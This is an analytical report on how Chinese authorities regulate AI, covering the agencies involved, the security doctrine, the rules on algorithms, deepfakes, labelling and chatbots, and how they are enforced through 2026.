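# How Chinese policymakers rank the risks of AI: social stability, ideological control and loss of control

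## Who makes Chinese AI policy, and how its priorities can be read

China was one of the first countries with binding national rules on artificial intelligence. Since 2021 its regulators have issued rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and, in April 2026, AI companions. Chinese officials also write about dangers that these rules barely address, such as mass unemployment, terrorists using a model to learn how to build a weapon, and AI systems escaping human control. The Chinese Communist Party does not publish a ranking of AI risks. Readers have to infer one from what Party and state bodies write, enforce and say in public, which requires some knowledge of who these bodies are.

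### The Party, the regulator and the ministries

Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, by a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, maps the Chinese bureaucracy as it stood in mid-2026. At the top are Xi Jinping, the Politburo (the Party's senior leadership) and its smaller Standing Committee. They steer the government through Party commissions, each responsible for one field, and through Party committees inside state bodies. But almost every AI regulation has come from the ministry level.

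Foreign observers often assume that Xi decides everything himself. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found little sign of this in the early AI rules. State media had not credited Xi with directing them, and many provisions went back to academics and think tanks. Xi sets a direction, officials work out the details, and nobody proposes anything that contradicts his stated wishes. (That judgement is three years older than Xi's own public remarks on loss of control.)

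The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is a state agency that also serves, under another name, as the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Xi used to chair the commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (2026), his article on internet governance in Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, lists all his titles above the text. To make a rule, the CAC first brings the problem to the Party's Central Committee. Once the committee approves, the CAC drafts the text, often with experts from other ministries' think tanks, and then has other ministries co-sign it. Sheehan points out that the co-signatures also help with enforcement later.

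TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, handles technical detail under the CAC's guidance. It also writes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of risks and countermeasures. Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Lab, chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety, which first met on 31 March 2026. The newsletter AI Safety in China lists vice-chairs from the national computer emergency centre, an industry ministry think tank, a police ministry research institute and a state centre for evaluating information security.

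The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the major development plans, including the 2017 AI plan and the 2025 "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. Below it, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across the ministries. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses of AI and co-signs the CAC's rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology was the key agency from 2017 to early 2020, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and has since moved towards planning, funding and advice.

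Two more ministries matter mainly for what they say. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence service. According to *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens 2025), it was created in 1983, partly out of fear of foreign infiltration, and its influence has grown under Xi. It did not sign the algorithm or deepfake rules, though it takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. Its minister, Chen Yixin, was a senior aide to Xi in Zhejiang province in the 2000s. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad and has put AI under its arms control department.

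### From laws to speeches

China has no national AI law. On 3 November 2026 an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on comprehensive legislation, as Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The State Council had already put the same aim on its agenda for the year, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). It had also announced work on an AI law in June 2023, and Sheehan thought at the time that a draft was possible by the end of 2024. For now, AI policy consists of documents that vary widely in force.

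| Document | Who issues it | What happens to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee; the president signs | Fines, closure or prosecution, if the law contains a duty to break |
| Departmental measure | The CAC, usually with other ministries | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service, and penalties under the laws behind the measure |
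| Mandatory standard | The national standards authorities; TC260 drafts those on cybersecurity | The product or service may not lawfully go on the market |
| Recommended standard | The same bodies | No penalty as such, but possible trouble with an official assessment |
| Policy opinion or plan | The Central Committee, the State Council or ministries | No direct penalty for a company; officials answer to their superiors |
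| Framework | TC260 | Nothing, until a standard or measure takes up its content |
| Speech or Party journal article | Leaders and ministers | Nothing in law; Party discipline for officials |

The highest-ranking documents do not always impose the strictest duties. In October 2025 the legislature added Article 20, on AI, to the Cybersecurity Law. AI Safety in China notes that the article is in the chapter on support and promotion. It commits the state to backing AI research, improving ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring, and imposes very few duties on companies.

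Most duties come from departmental measures, each written for one kind of technology, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. For example, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions on 10 April 2026, with effect from 15 July, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Under Article 21 of the 2023 measures on generative AI, regulators punish violations according to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn a provider, criticise it publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

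Under China's Standardization Law, nobody may sell or provide anything that fails a mandatory standard, while recommended standards are voluntary. In practice, the distinction is less strict, because the CAC requires certain models to be registered and tested before release, and technical standards describe the tests. A company that wants to pass has good reason to follow those standards even if they are voluntary.

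Policy opinions mostly assign tasks to officials. In MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), for instance, eight agencies jointly set out a programme for AI in industry. A manufacturer that ignores the programme breaks no rule, though it may miss out on official support.

A speech by Xi has no legal force, but it can lead many people to act. On 28 November 2025 he told a Politburo study session that a Party unable to master the internet would be unable to stay in power for long. The following June the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned the heads of the provincial cyberspace offices and managers of internet platforms to Beijing. *中央网信办召开全国网络生态治理工作会议* (2026), the CAC's account of the meeting, presents the speech as the basis for tasks including tighter control of new kinds of apps and better management of user accounts. Executives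 from Douyin (the Chinese TikTok), Xiaohongshu and Weibo reported on their work. In September the Party's cyberspace committee in Henan province demanded strict use of the "responsibility systems" that make officials answerable for online ideology, as Liu and Zhang reported in *省委网络安全和信息化委员会会议召开* (2026). A local official who ignored the speech would risk his career, and a platform that did so could expect attention in the next clean-up campaign.

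### Why political security comes first

The doctrine behind much of this is the "overall national security outlook", which Xi presented on 15 April 2014 at the first meeting of the Party's Central National Security Commission. It extends national security to almost every field of government, from the armed forces and territory to the economy, biology and data, but the fields are not equal. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, a 2024 article for the doctrine's tenth anniversary, Chen calls political security the root and highest form of national security and says it should come first. He divides it into the security of the regime (the Party's hold on power), of the political system and of ideology.

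The case for this order depends on the role the Party gives itself. Chen describes the security of the people as the purpose of all national security work, and the Party's absolute leadership as its fundamental guarantee. If only the Party can keep the people safe, a premise that a critic would reject, then whatever weakens the Party endangers everything else too.

Ideology belongs to political security by definition, since the Party treats rival beliefs as a threat to its right to rule. Social stability matters to political security because risks in other fields can spread into politics, which Chen tells officials to prevent. Street protest is the obvious way for a wave of layoffs or a frightening rumour to become a political risk. Greitens stresses how prominent foreign subversion is in the outlook as a cause of unrest at home, so officials may suspect foreign involvement even in a local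 grievance.

These ideas become legal duties for AI companies. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* explains that the 2023 generative AI measures require providers to prevent content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity and social stability. The same priorities appear in routine provincial business, such as the Henan committee's instructions, which put political security first, then ideological security, then social stability. The risks of AI applications come further down, in a passage on technical defences.

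Chen's article lists AI alongside biology and data as a "non-traditional" risk but does not explain the risk. The outlook clearly covers a chatbot that spreads forbidden opinions. It is less clear how a system that nobody controls would fit, although Sheehan and Singer (2025) observe in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control.

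### Anquan, controllable, loss of control

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so an English translator has to choose between them, and the choice can change what a document seems to be about. For example, developers of certain algorithms must complete a 算法安全自评估报告. This could be translated as an "algorithm safety self-assessment", which sounds like a check for malfunctions that might hurt users, or as an "algorithm security self-assessment", which sounds like a check for threats to the network or the state. Sheehan uses "security" and notes that "safety" would also be possible. The requirement applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning those that could sway opinion or help people organise, so a purely technical reading is surely too narrow.

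The translation newsletter ChinAI avoids choosing between "safety" and "security" by printing "Safety/Security". Even when the term is translated correctly, the concepts differ in substance. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) uses standards that the CAC released in March 2025 as an example to argue that parts of China's official idea of AI safety are unsafe by the norms of freer societies.

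"Controllable" (可控) is even vaguer. Xi called in 2018 for AI that is safe (or secure), reliable and controllable, and officials have repeated the phrase since. It can mean that the Party can steer a system's output, that intruders cannot get into the system, that China can build it without foreign suppliers, or that a human operator can switch it off. Only the last meaning concerns loss of control over AI, so a call for "controllable AI" is weak evidence of concern about that risk.

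Officials also use "loss of control" (失控) loosely. Strictly, it means that an AI system acts outside human control, but the 2025 version of the Framework warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. As Sheehan and Singer explain, the worry there is that extremists could get the knowledge through an AI system. In that case, the system may be doing exactly what its user asks.

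### Four signs of priority

Four things in the public record suggest how much a danger matters to the leadership: the legal force of the rules against it, the effort put into enforcing them, its place in official texts, and the rank of the people who speak about it.

Legal force is probably the best of these signs of priority, because ministries have to agree on a binding rule and companies have to pay to comply with it. By this measure, politically sensitive content was well ahead in October 2025, when Sheehan and Singer called control over it the core driver of China's binding AI rules. But the CAC drafted those rules, and its job is to control online content. If another agency had led, the same Politburo might have ended up with different rules. The absence of a rule also doesn't prove that policymakers are indifferent to a risk. Sheehan and Singer judged that Beijing was giving more weight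 to AI's benefits than to its risks, which is a reason to hold back on regulation of any kind. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the CAC as in no hurry to add binding rules after those on generative AI, and content to exert influence through TC260.

Enforcement shows which rules officials care about, but it also favours violations that are easy to detect. An inspector can find out in a minute whether a chatbot will give a forbidden answer, but needs far more skill and time to find out whether an AI agent would evade its operator. Published cases are also an incomplete record, because agencies choose which ones to announce. Where a model needs approval before release, much of the pressure on its developer never results in a case.

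The order of items in a Chinese official text is usually deliberate, and the Henan instructions follow the doctrine closely. Still, a formula that every committee repeats is weak evidence of what its members discussed. Technical documents may order items on a different basis. The 2025 Framework lists human control of AI systems first in an appendix on trustworthy AI, at a time when binding rules were mainly about content. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in the whole document and leave open how the Party ranks them.

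A single sentence from Xi carries more weight than an entire ministry report, but his sentences tend to be broad enough for several ministries to claim. Ministers speak for their own institutions, so a security minister is likely to see threats. They sometimes disagree in public. Greitens recounts that the Ministry of State Security posted a warning about spying by foreign consultancies while Premier Li Qiang and economic officials were assuring guests at the China Development Forum of the country's openness. The audience also matters, since a warning about AI at an international summit may be intended more as diplomacy than as domestic policy.

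The deliberations are closed, so outsiders cannot check such inferences against them. Sheehan, who has followed Chinese AI policy for years, describes parts of his own map as informed speculation. The leadership gave the NDRC its coordinating role after ChatGPT appeared but never announced it. The visible sign is that the agency has been the second signatory on key regulations since mid-2023. On 6 November 2026 the legislature's Standing Committee removed Li Lecheng as head of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, one of the main ministries for AI. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported the decision in a single sentence and gave no reason.

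## 2017 to 2022: controllable AI, recommendation algorithms and deepfakes

### The 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, China's first national strategy for AI. Most of it is industrial policy. According to DigiChina's translation, *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion in 2030. The State Council also aimed to have the first AI laws and ethical norms by 2025, along with the ability to assess and control the security of AI.

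The State Council's 2017 AI plan discusses risks in one paragraph near the beginning and some lines near the end. It warned that AI might change the structure of employment, upset law and social ethics, violate privacy and strain international relations. It expected far-reaching effects on government, economic security, social stability and global governance. The plan prioritized jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. It proposed retraining and lifelong learning for workers, research on civil and criminal liability, and early safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots. The first AI rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) instead dealt with news feeds and faked video.

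The plan describes AI as a possible threat to social stability and also as a way to protect it. The State Council expected AI systems to detect changes in "group cognition" promptly and help the authorities respond, and it called this role in keeping order irreplaceable. Papadopoulou (2025), in *Geopolitics*, reads the plan as part of a model of government built on central control, ideological alignment and social stability. That reading fits this passage, but it fits less well with the long lists of research topics and industries that make up most of the document.

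The plan lists "robot alienation" (机器人异化) among the international problems that China wanted to study with other countries. The State Council did not define the phrase. It might refer to machines escaping control, since the Chinese word for alienation can mean turning into something else. It could also refer to unhappy factory workers, since the same word is the Marxist term for people's estrangement from what they make. The plan also calls for the "safe, reliable, and controllable" development of AI, more than a year before Xi used the same three adjectives.

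### What "controllable" meant from 2018 to 2021

On 31 October 2018 the Politburo held a study session on AI, where Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured. According to the state media summary, Xi spoke mostly about catching up. He wanted China to advance basic theory and control the core technologies. He also told officials to study and prevent AI's potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). He asked for more research on legal, ethical and social questions. Officials could have followed these instructions by focusing only on hacking, reliance on foreign chips and job losses.

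The ethics documents came from an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology, which issued eight governance principles in June 2019. Under the one headed "safe and controllable", AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and harder to tamper with. These requirements apply as much to ordinary systems, such as a bank's credit model, as to advanced AI. The last principle, on "agile governance", is closer to the concern about loss of control, because it says research should continue into the potential risks of more advanced future AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute with government backing, had been more explicit a month earlier. Its Beijing AI Principles encourage research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities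 in all areas. Chinese researchers were therefore discussing the idea by 2019.

The committee's Ethical Norms of September 2021 are the plainest of these texts on human control. People should be free to refuse an AI service, to leave an interaction at any time and to stop a system at any time, so that AI is "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). The committee presented control as a right of the person using the system, alongside privacy and fairness. It took for granted that a system would stop when told to, an assumption that someone afraid of losing control would question first.

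In 2019 and 2021 the experts were probably thinking at least partly about AI escaping human control, but there is little sign of that concern in Xi's 2018 remarks. Neither ethics document was binding, and the ministry behind them was losing its lead on AI policy to the CAC.

### ZAO and the first rule on faked video

The Chinese app ZAO launched on 30 August 2019. Users uploaded a selfie, and within seconds the app put their face on an actor's body in a well-known film clip. Within days it topped Apple's free download chart in China. Users then complained about the user agreement, which gave the company free, permanent and transferable rights over their images. Some wondered whether strangers could fool face-payment systems, and WeChat, the country's main messaging app, restricted links to ZAO. The company rewrote the agreement. On 3 September MIIT, the industry ministry, called in managers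 of Momo, the social media company behind the app, to discuss data security.

The ministry had treated ZAO as a privacy problem. The rule that the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued in November mainly addressed what fake media might lead people to believe. From 1 January 2020, anyone who used deep learning or virtual reality to make unreal audio or video had to label it conspicuously, and nobody could use such tools to make fake news. The responses differed partly because different agencies were acting. ZAO may also have only sped up a rule that the CAC already wanted.

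The new Civil Code, which took effect in January 2021, gave people whose faces appear in deepfake videos a legal remedy of their own. It forbids anyone to infringe another person's rights over their likeness by faking it with information technology, but the victim has to sue to enforce those rights.

### Recommendation algorithms

The CAC's next AI rules grew out of a dispute over how apps chose news. ByteDance's news app, Toutiao, used an algorithm to pick stories for each reader, which took the choice away from editors whom the Party could instruct. In September 2017 the website of the Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, ran a series of commentaries attacking this kind of feed. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for jokes and short videos, and the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised for content at odds with core socialist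 values. In September 2020 a magazine investigation described a different problem, with delivery drivers running red lights to meet deadlines set by an algorithm.

The provisions on recommendation algorithms cover both matters. The CAC and three other agencies issued them on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. The full text is in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Companies must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and show content that reflects them on front pages, trending lists and pop-ups. They may not create fake accounts or likes, or manipulate trending lists to influence public opinion. When they find unlawful information, they must stop its spread at once, keep records and report to the CAC.

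Other articles protect users and workers. Users can switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags a company has attached to them. Companies may not lead minors into addiction or charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. They must also protect the pay and rest of the workers they assign jobs to.

The final version added a ban on generating fake news, making it stricter on news than the draft, and removed an explicit ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", as DigiChina notes. It also added protection for the elderly, particularly against fraud. Consumer protection was a serious part of the provisions alongside censorship, since the articles on drivers and prices answered real complaints.

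Companies must file their algorithms only if their services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a test that the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security defined in November 2018. Their definition lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, livestreaming and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one). It also includes any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can move people to take part in a particular activity, so it covers almost any service where strangers can communicate. In March 2021 the two agencies held talks with eleven companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, about voice-chat apps and deepfake tools, and told them to carry out the security assessments required for services that meet the test.

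The test measures a service's reach, so it covers a crude face-swapping filter in a video app but not a far more capable model that only a laboratory's own staff can use. This makes sense for a regulator worried about crowds, but it would be an odd criterion for one worried about what a model could do by itself.

Filing in 2022 was fairly light. The company had ten working days after launch to report its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment. If the papers were complete, the cyberspace office had thirty working days to issue a number, and the text gave it no ground for refusing. (Filing became much closer to a licence under the 2023 rules on chatbots.)

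The provisions set their own fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about 1,500 to 15,000 dollars, for companies that refuse to correct a violation or whose violation is serious. In either case, the regulator must also suspend updates to the service. The fines cover only some duties, including filing algorithms with the regulator, not faking engagement and letting users turn off personalisation. The regulator has to use other laws for violations involving fake news, minors' welfare or drivers' pay.

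### The deep synthesis provisions

On 25 November 2022, the CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security issued provisions on deep synthesis, the legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio or video. The provisions took effect on 10 January 2023. The definition included question-and-answer dialogue, so China had issued rules covering chatbots five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The CAC soon decided that more rules were needed.

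Article 6 is the core of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in English in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The article bars people from using deep synthesis for activities that endanger national security and interests, harm the image of the nation, harm the public interest, disturb economic or social order, or harm the rights of others. A separate sentence bans fake news. The algorithm provisions have a similar list, but it doesn't mention the nation's image. Harm to the nation's image is a broad category that would easily cover a satirical video of a leader.

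Companies that offer deep synthesis must verify their users' identities, for example by phone number or identity card, and block unverified users from publishing. They must review users' inputs and the outputs, by machine or by hand, and keep a database of features that mark illegal content. If a tool edits faces or voices, the company must prompt the user to tell the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. Such tools also need a security assessment. If somebody uses the service to spread false information, the company must act to dispel the rumour, keep records and report to the authorities.

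The filing duty again uses the 2018 test. It applies both to companies that deal with the public and to "technical supporters", which supply the model or software behind somebody else's app. App stores must check the filings and assessments of the apps they carry.

Article 22 of the provisions relies on penalties in existing laws rather than setting its own fine, with heavier penalties for serious consequences. The police handle lesser offences against public order, and the courts handle crimes. If the authorities find a large security risk, they can make a company suspend updates or stop registering new users, which may harm a growing app more than a fine would.

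### Labels from September 2025

Since January 2023, companies had been required to label synthetic content that might confuse the public, but the rules included little detail on how to do so. On 14 March 2025, the CAC and three other bodies published labelling measures and a mandatory national standard, both of which took effect on 1 September 2025. The same day, police announced a case that illustrates the kind of content the measures were meant to address. According to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, police said a man named Xu had used an app's AI writing feature to invent a story about a top celebrity gambling away his fortune abroad. Many readers assumed the celebrity was the singer Jay Chou, and his company had to deny it.

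The system uses two kinds of label. The visible one tells the audience that AI made the content. For video, the standard requires words such as "AI generated" at the edge or corner of the opening frame for at least two seconds, in characters at least 5% as tall as the frame's shorter side, according to Geopolitechs' translation, *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

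The hidden label is stored in the file's metadata, the descriptive data attached to a file. It records whether the content is AI-generated, which company produced it, which platform distributed it, and a reference number from each. Regulators can in principle trace a file back to its source, but only the most recent platform stays on record, because the CAC wanted to spare companies the cost of storing the whole chain.

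Cost also explains a larger gap in the measures, which encourage digital watermarks but don't require them. Metadata is easy to lose, for instance when someone records a video off a screen. A watermark is harder to remove because it is embedded in the picture or sound itself. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC bureau responsible for the technical side, explained the choice in a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. He writes that many small and medium-sized platforms could not have managed watermarks, and that for a similar reason the CAC did not require platforms to detect AI content.

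Yu reports that in the first four months the main AI services labelled more than 150 billion items, while Douyin, Weibo and other large platforms added notices to more than 220 million, about 0.15% as many. Most of the gap is probably harmless, because people rarely publish what they ask a chatbot to produce. In a survey, 60% of internet users said the labels helped them recognise AI content, but the secretariat of TC260, which is not a neutral party, ran that survey. None of these figures measures how much unlabelled AI content got through.

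### A faked disaster announcement

Suppose a man uses a phone app to clone the face and voice of his city's mayor. He makes a thirty-second clip in which the mayor announces that a dam upstream has burst and tells everyone to leave.

The toolmaker has the first chance to stop him. It must know who he is, and it should already have assessed the security of a tool that edits faces and voices. It must also prompt him to get the mayor's consent and review both his request and the result. If the clip passes review, the toolmaker must put a visible label on the opening frame and a hidden one in the file. The visible label has to last for only two of the clip's thirty seconds. The man can also ask for a copy with no visible label. Article 9 of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (AGORA, 2025) allows this if the user agreement makes his own duties clear and the toolmaker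 keeps logs for at least six months, which the police would later use to find him.

The uploader must declare that the clip is AI-generated and use the platform's label, and may not maliciously remove or hide a label. Labelling the clip would not make it lawful, because the deep synthesis provisions forbid fake news even when it is labelled. The heaviest penalties come from the Criminal Law, which since 2015 has made it an offence to invent disasters or other emergencies and spread the story online. The offence carries up to three years in prison, or up to seven if the consequences are serious. In milder cases the police can detain someone for several days.

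The platform begins with the metadata. What it finds there determines the notice it has to show:

| What the platform finds | Notice it must add |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the file | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the uploader declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but visible labels or other traces of AI | Suspected AI-generated content |

If the platform finds none of these, it adds no label and the mayor appears to be real. Some platforms do more than the minimum, such as Douyin, which uses its own detection tools when creators fail to declare AI content, according to Caixin Global (2025). Once a platform discovers that the clip is unlawful, the algorithm provisions require it to stop the spread at once, take measures such as deletion, and report the clip, even if it is labelled.

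The safeguards are weakest when there is no toolmaker to regulate. If the man runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, on his own computer, no company checks his identity or adds a hidden label. The safeguards then depend on his own declaration, which he won't make, and on a detector that the platform isn't required to have.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Regulators began to enforce the labelling rules within three months. In November 2025 they summoned the operators of a batch of apps, set deadlines for corrections, and removed apps from stores or shut them down, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025). In February 2026 they announced that 13,421 accounts had been penalised and more than 543,000 items removed, according to TechNode (2026). By early May more than 98,000 accounts had been removed for unlabelled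 AI content, according to *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

The best-known action concerned ByteDance. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that inspections had found labelling failures in three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying (known abroad as CapCut), the AI character app Maoxiang, and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, reported the CAC's statement that local offices had summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties" on the staff responsible. Reuters carried the same statement and noted that it gave no details of the penalties, so how much the action cost ByteDance is not established.

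A smaller company in Sichuan fared worse. Its mini-program offered AI chat and image generation without visible labels, hidden labels or a security assessment, and the CAC ordered it offline. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes the case, one of those the CAC published on 15 September 2026. Fines can also be larger than in 2022. The amended Cybersecurity Law has raised the maximum for serious violations to 10 million yuan since January, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

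In April the CAC had also begun a wider campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, 26,000 accounts and 6 million items of content, according to figures Cui (2026) obtained from the CAC in July for *1.4万余款AI产品、2.6万余个账号被处置！网信办出手了*. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that the second phase had dealt with 2,400 websites and apps, 49,000 accounts and 5.61 million items by 2 September. The regulator seems to have targeted the tools first and then the people using them. These totals count enforcement actions and don't show whether faked content became rarer.

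### Which harms come first

The order of harms depends on whether one reads the rules or the published cases.

| Text | Harms, in the order given |
|---|---|
| Algorithm provisions, Article 6 | National security and public interest; economic and social order; rights of others |
| Deep synthesis provisions, Article 6 | National security and interests; the nation's image; public interest; economic and social order; rights of others; fake news |
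| Labelling measures, Article 1 (purposes) | Rights of citizens and organisations; public interest |
| CAC's campaign cases, September 2026 | Distorted classics; false information; impersonation; violence and vulgarity; harm to minors; fake commenters; illegal apps |

Both the algorithm provisions and the deep synthesis provisions put national security first, as Party doctrine would suggest. Telecom fraud comes at or near the end of the list of management systems that companies need, and the algorithm provisions mention it again only in the article on elderly users. The deep synthesis provisions have a separate article on rumour but none on damage to reputation, which falls under the rights of others and is also covered by the consent rule and the Civil Code.

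The labelling measures reverse the pattern and omit national security from their stated purposes. This means little, since the measures are based on the Cybersecurity Law and the earlier provisions. Yu's own list of dangers starts with disinformation and deepfake fraud and works up to threats to "social stability and national security".

The list of campaign cases in 每日经济新闻's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) opens with accounts that used AI to rewrite two classic novels, *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West*, with their heroes out of character. The second item combines faked disaster and rescue scenes with superstition and digital salespeople who mislead the elderly, and in it the CAC complains of people "causing panic". None of the seven items is openly political. Political fakes may be rare, platforms may delete them without needing a campaign, or the CAC may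 prefer not to publicize them.

On 18 August 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published 14 cases of rumours that had hurt businesses, several of them involving AI. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) reports that a man in Henan faked a car crash and posted it on Douyin, and that another in Guangxi faked one with a branded vehicle and the head of a company to attract followers. A man in Jiangsu instead took a carmaker's genuine video of a drifting manoeuvre and told people that AI had made it. Most offenders received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

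## 2023: rules on what chatbots may say

### Text without an author

The deep synthesis provisions already covered chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but officials had written them with faked faces and voices in mind. Their labelling requirement helps viewers recognise a faked video, but it does little about a chatbot that gives a frank account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, because the user already knows that a machine wrote it. Sheehan also notes that the provisions covered only internet services, so they didn't apply to a model running offline.

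China built its online censorship around platforms and posts. A post has an author whom the police can find, and it stays up long enough for the platform to review and delete it. The Carnegie Endowment recounts that the Party could also hold a person responsible for featuring a news story, until Toutiao began choosing stories by algorithm. With a chatbot, no person writes the text either. The model composes its answer after the question arrives and may word it differently the next time, so there is nothing to review beforehand. A filter can block listed words, but people can ask about 1989 without using any of them.

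The model's training text may also include foreign accounts of Chinese politics. In early 2023 Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, asked ChatGPT in English and Chinese about Tiananmen and the mass detentions in Xinjiang, and got inconsistent answers. Freedom House (2023), a US human rights group, attributes this to the Party's greater dominance over online material in simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland. If so, choosing the training text is partly a political decision.

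ChatYuan, the first Chinese chatbot in the style of ChatGPT, went offline in February 2023, days after its launch, for violating regulations, according to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China’s online censorship?* (2023). Screenshots published by Taiwan News show it calling Russia's invasion of Ukraine a war of aggression and saying there was no room for optimism about China's economy. It also called Xi a great leader and open-minded. The chatbot had been trained on both flattering and unflattering material, and its makers could not be sure which it would reproduce.

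That same month regulators told Tencent and Alibaba not to offer access to ChatGPT, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review. Tencent suspended several mini-programs on WeChat that claimed to provide it, including imitations with no connection to OpenAI. A person familiar with the matter told the newspaper Nikkei that some users would inevitably ask politically sensitive questions and that the platform would be held responsible for the results, according to TechHQ's *China clamping down on ChatGPT and tech giants offering similar services*. Companies therefore expected to be liable before the CAC had written any rule specifically for chatbots.

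### The April draft and the July text

The CAC published a draft of the rules on 11 April 2023, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. On 10 July the CAC and six other bodies issued the final version, the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) has the full text. Both versions use "provider" for a company that offers a chatbot, including one that only sells access to its model through a programming interface.

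| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the output | Content must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Forbidden answers | Filtering, then retraining or similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Prompt removal, correction by retraining or other means, and a report to the authorities; no deadline |
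| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases where other laws set no penalty | No separate fine; regulators can still suspend the service |
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt, if the mainland public has no access |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services that could sway opinion or organise people |
| Users' identity | Real-name checks | A service agreement with registered users |
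| Overreliance and addiction | Protection for all users | Protection for minors |
| Services from abroad | No clause | The CAC can have them blocked |

The draft's least realistic requirement was that chatbots' output be true. A language model produces likely sequences of words without checking them against established facts, so its output is sometimes false. Under the draft, a provider would have been in breach if its chatbot gave the wrong year for a battle. The training data posed the same problem on a larger scale, since no company can verify text from millions of websites. The July version asks providers to work toward truthfulness rather than guarantee it.

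Meeting the deadline for retraining would have been expensive. A filter sits outside the model and blocks certain text, whereas retraining changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. Because no single parameter contains the answer about Taiwan, developers have to train the model on many examples and then check that it hasn't lost other abilities. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* explains that the deadline would have forced companies to do this outside their normal development cycle, even for old versions. It would have been especially hard on open-source developers.

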